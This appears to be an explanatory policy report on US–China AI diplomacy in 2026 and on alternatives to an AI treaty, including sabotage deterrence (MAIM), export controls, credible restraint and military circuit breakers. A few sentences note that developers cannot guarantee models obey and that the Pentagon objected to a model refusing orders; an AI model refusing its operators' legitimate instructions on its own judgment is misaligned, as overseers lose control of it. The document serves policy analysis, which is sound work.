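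Mythos was probably not the only cause of the new dialogue. The talks grew partly out of trade negotiations led by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The shock over Mythos also deepened suspicion. After a representative of a Chinese research institute asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, some of Trump's staff became more convinced that Beijing would go to any length to close the gap, Exame reports.

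The shock led to talks on a narrow problem. At the May summit, the two delegations discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting powerful models, David Lawder of Reuters reported. Neither government had to restrain its own armed forces. By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts expected no slowdown. The leaders instead announced a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

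Leaders can also agree to talk when they have no one able to carry out what is agreed. The Asia Society argues that in both the United States and China, the people who can test frontier models lack authority, while the officials with authority lack the expertise. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the main American testing centre after four days in the job because of earlier work at Anthropic. The Geneva channel of 2024 did not continue after the change of administration, and the Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's reliance on generalist diplomats.

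A shock can help produce agreements when diplomats have prepared, as happened after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water that August. They had been negotiating on tests since 1958, and they settled a dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect in 1957 because it helped convince Americans that they were losing a missile race.

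Governments can prepare for a shock without deciding in advance what to limit. IFP, a US think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for Plan A, estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, less than a quarter of what the Pentagon requested for AI computing in 2027.

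## Could anything else restrain states?

Governments can restrain a rival without an international agreement, through anything from informal understandings to threats of sabotage. Several powerful governments say they do not want an agreement, and preparing for one makes sense only if governments will eventually want it.

### The case against a treaty

Donald Trump has said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, the term his administration uses for AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Russia told the UN secretary-general in 2024 that it saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. Israel has argued in Geneva that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

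There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law, since general rules last longer than technical ones and humanitarian law covered remotely piloted drones without amendment. But states disagree about what the law requires of an autonomous weapon, and each government judges its own weapons. A shared text could settle some of those disagreements. A government that believes the law already forbids the worst weapons should also lose little by accepting one, yet Russia reportedly objected in Geneva even to mentioning prohibitions.

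Another objection is that rules would bind only the law-abiding. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, had asked how the US would respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. This objection is strong when a rule seriously limits a state's defences and a dangerous rival stays outside it. Five European states decided that this was true of the landmine treaty when they left it.

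A treaty can be conditional, however. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 ban on gas warfare, they declared that it would bind them only towards other members, and only while their enemies also kept to it. Such a condition would suit rules on how armies use software. If one update can remove a human approval step, an army can quickly remove its own after an enemy does. The ease of updating makes cheating hard to detect, but it also means that a government gives up less by joining.

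Trump's objection that global control would slow useful technology is reasonable when applied to broad limits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban even training runs smaller than those used to build dozens of existing models, which would hold back science as well as hacking. The objection is much weaker against a rule on who approves a strike, because civilian uses of AI don't require weapons that pick their own targets.

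The Trump administration has also restricted AI for security reasons. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable, its public model (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). The president seems to object less to limits than to other governments having a say in them, so he might accept a deal with one rival more easily than a UN treaty.

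Any substitute for a treaty works only if a rival has reason to believe a government's promise or threat, and the government has reason to follow through even when it would benefit from not doing so.

### What the US and China have agreed

The two governments have reached several understandings on AI since 2024, but have not always described them in the same way.

| Date | Understanding | Who has stated it publicly |
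|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Both governments, though only the US spoke of a "protocol" to keep models from non-state groups |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview |

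The September understanding has the firmest basis, because both governments published statements. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, which includes AI. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. It is unclear whether the next exchange on AI, planned for November, took place.

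Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but the quoted words do not mention military decisions.

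Bessent also gave two versions of the rule in the same interview. The broad version requires humans to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the narrow one bars AI from acting alone in "major military actions". The broad version would forbid a drone that chooses its own target, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, but the narrow version would probably allow it, because a person launched the drone and a single drone is not a major operation. The kind of planning behind the Minab school strike would satisfy both versions, since people approved the target at every stage.

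Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Liao added that China's armed forces want AI partly to act faster than their adversaries.

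MacCarthy and Schonander want the US-China dialogue to be a regular exchange of technical methods, such as ways of testing models before release, and write that the governments "should not aim at a binding treaty, or even shared norms". They want it to follow the example of the 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the pledge, but each would have kept humans in control anyway.

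A pledge like that passes the test because neither side wants to break it. But an army could gain from breaking an unwritten promise to limit faster targeting, so such a promise is least reliable when a rival most needs to rely on it.

The dialogue could still grow into a framework. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants it to lead to modest constraints on both countries' AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the governments to define red lines, including on autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too much too soon, but even the modest exchange they propose would give both countries shared testing methods, which inspectors could use later. The planned military memorandum could also define what counts as a "major" operation. But leaders might cite an unwritten understanding as a reason to refuse a written one.

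### Threatening sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would disrupt the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and finally by bombing data centres. The three argued that if every state expected this, none would try to dominate the others.

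The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threat is different because nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for how large a prize would tempt a state to strike first: (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage if that fails and *I* is the cost of trying. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must exceed 102 when *π* is 50%, and 910 when it is 10%. Missiles hidden in submarines keep the chance of disarming a nuclear state low. In the model, a state that loses the AI race has no comparable way to hit back.

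Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM does not need retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival finishes. Such sabotage has precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. These cases show that states are willing to sabotage dangerous programmes, but not that the threat of sabotage makes a rival stop. None of the targets had a nuclear arsenal comparable to China's or America's.

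The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state that stops its programme loses it, just as it would if a rival destroyed it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, the programme costs 1 and stopping is worth 0. If sabotage succeeds with probability *q*, continuing is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 1, so the state gains by continuing if sabotage is less than 90% likely to succeed. If successful attackers also inflict further damage worth 10, the threshold falls to 45%, but they would then be threatening something closer to war.

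Sabotage may not be reliable enough to reach the higher threshold. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers could resume work from the last undamaged version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. In two tabletop exercises on AI, players acting as the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

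States would also have to know when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a red line at AI that carries out AI research with no human help. But AI already does part of that work, so a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which clearly justified an attack. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that the US might attack chips that China had bought for ordinary cloud services, mistaking them for a superintelligence project, or might miss a real breakthrough. American officials said that DeepSeek's progress surprised them in January 2025, although US intelligence agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years.

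Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They also think vague red lines can still deter. The US has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. A state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research.

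The threat of sabotage could weaken as defences improve. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet states have good reasons to protect their projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the US commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want to make the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival expects to gain less from being first.

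Hendrycks and Khoja call their measures "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, because states that fear sabotage would have a reason to let others see what they are doing. This is plausible if sabotage is the agreed penalty for a violation that inspectors have confirmed. Without an agreement, the threat of sabotage could discourage states from making one, since a register of their chips would also be a list of targets. MIRI would draw the red lines much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because these activities are easier to monitor. MAIM would not restrain drones or targeting software already in use.

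### Export controls

Export controls let the US restrict chip sales without China's agreement. According to Bessent, the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, Nvidia's second-best. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

Export controls on chips mainly slow the training and use of large models. They do much less about small weapons, which can run on hobbyist computers like those found in Russian drones. They also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

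Chip export controls would have mixed effects on a later agreement. A bigger American lead would give the US more time to respond if China broke a pause on frontier AI. But inspectors would want to check China's declaration of its chips against chipmakers' sales records, and foreign companies have no record of chips that China makes itself. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The controls also make talks harder, as they did in Geneva in 2024.

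MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want export controls kept out of the dialogue, and they reject trading better chips for limits on Chinese models. This is sensible for talks about shared dangers, where neither side needs an extra incentive to take part. A treaty limiting China's computing power would be different, because China would probably want something in return, and access to chips is one of the few things it wants that the US can offer. If the US refused to trade that access, export controls would remain a substitute for an agreement.

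### Showing restraint alone

A state could instead try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the US could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". The US would still build the AI. The aim is to keep a frightened rival from starting a war before the US gets too far ahead.

In their model, even a large sacrifice may not convince a rival of a government's good faith. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war. An aggressive US would gain 50 by trampling its rival, and a restrained US would gain nothing. A restrained government would give up 8 on a gesture of good faith if that prevented the war. An aggressive government would do the same, since it would end up with 42 instead of losing 10. It would give up as much as 60, while a restrained government would give up at most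 10, so the rival can't tell from the gesture which kind of government it faces.

A penalty that applies only if the US dominates its rival works better, but it has to be at least 50. Damage to a country's reputation is one such penalty, but a state that dominated all the others might not care what they thought of it. A promise may also lapse once the officials who made it leave office.

Patell and Guest look for measures that would make such a promise more credible. The last three in the table are speculative.

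| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Repeated contact gives evidence of intentions | Words cost nothing |
| Telling AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | A model would refuse to help with trampling | Developers cannot guarantee that models will obey |
| A bigger role for Congress in first strikes and covert action | A president would find it harder to act alone | A law covering only operations expected to last over a week could miss a fast AI attack |
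| Keeping American AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if the US attacked | The US might take them back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only after an attack | The US could not use them to start a war | Either side might deceive the sensors |
| Automatic loss of key military systems after a first strike | Punishment would not need anyone's decision | A false alarm could trigger it |

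How much reassurance a rival needs depends on how likely it thinks the US is to gain a decisive lead. Suppose being trampled by the US would be ten times as bad for the rival as fighting a preventive war. The rival then has reason to attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10%. If it is certain that the US will gain the lead, it will prefer to wait only if it thinks the chance that the US would abuse that lead is below 10%. If it thinks the US has only a 20% chance of gaining the lead, it can put the chance of abuse at 40% and still prefer to wait, because the overall chance of being trampled is 8% (20% of 40%).

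Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult if a rival is certain that the US will gain a decisive lead, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. Recent American conduct makes credible restraint harder. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need approval from Congress for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. The Pentagon's objection to Claude would also apply to a model that refused orders on grounds of sovereignty.

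These measures could lead to an agreement, because rivals would need many of the same inspection tools to verify both. Two states could also adopt some of the measures together. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### A treaty among willing states

If the Geneva talks fail again in 2028, willing states could write their own treaty, as they did on landmines. They could also take a treaty to the UN General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia never joined. The US signed but did not ratify, and Trump withdrew American support in 2019.

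A similar vote on autonomous weapons would probably pass, since 163 states backed the October 2026 resolution. However, many governments that vote for talks might not accept a strict ban, and a vote cannot make any state join a treaty. For example, no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Members would have some reason to keep such a treaty, because a breach would damage their standing with governments that cared about the issue. But they could not count on Russia, the US or Israel to keep to it, so a state facing one of these armies might refuse to join or might later leave. The treaty would be easier to keep if it regulated autonomous weapons instead of banning them all, because members could still defend themselves with weapons that had passed the required tests.

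The treaty could affect states outside it by banning its members from exporting autonomous weapons, targeting software or specialised parts. It would also give courts and investigators a definition of human control. But governments that openly reject a rule while it is becoming customary law can claim it does not bind them. If the US and Russia openly objected, the treaty could strengthen the rule for most of the world while making it easier for those two to claim an exemption.

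Such a treaty could still start a wider framework, as long as other states could join later. Most governments have preferred the CCW because the main military powers take part in it. Leaving it too early would reduce the pressure on those powers, but staying indefinitely would let them decide whether any rules exist. A deadline of 2028 would give them two more years to negotiate and give the other states time to prepare a text.

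### Circuit breakers

Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because armies have too much to gain from them. He told Rodriguez that narrower measures, including "circuit breakers", are vital. He fears a "flash war", in which machines on both sides escalate faster than people can follow, much as trading programs can crash a stock market within minutes.

Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, because every trade passes through their computers. No one has similar control over a war. Scharre said, "There's no rough way to call timeout." He finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but does not know how to make one work.

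Each army could instead build limits into its own systems. Since at least the 1980s, armies and navies have had air defences that can fire automatically at missiles arriving too fast for people to react. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, and accidents like that give an army its own reasons to limit when automatic modes are on and to keep a way of switching them off. A rival could believe that some of those limits exist because it would see their effects.

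The US and Soviet navies agreed in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met every year to discuss complaints. Neither navy needed inspectors, because its own crews could see a breach, and both wanted to avoid collisions that might start a war. A similar agreement could require uncrewed ships and aircraft to carry identifying signals, keep their distance, hold fire in peacetime unless attacked, and turn back when they received an agreed warning.

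Such rules would do much more to prevent an accidental war than to slow one already under way. Once fighting had begun, an enemy could fake the signal to turn back, or ask for a pause and use it to bring up more drones.

The US and China could put such rules into the memorandum on military crisis communication that they promised in September. Officers would have to agree on what counts as an attack, who may switch on automatic fire and how quickly a person must be able to stop it. The two countries could adopt the rules without a treaty, but the definitions would also be useful in one.
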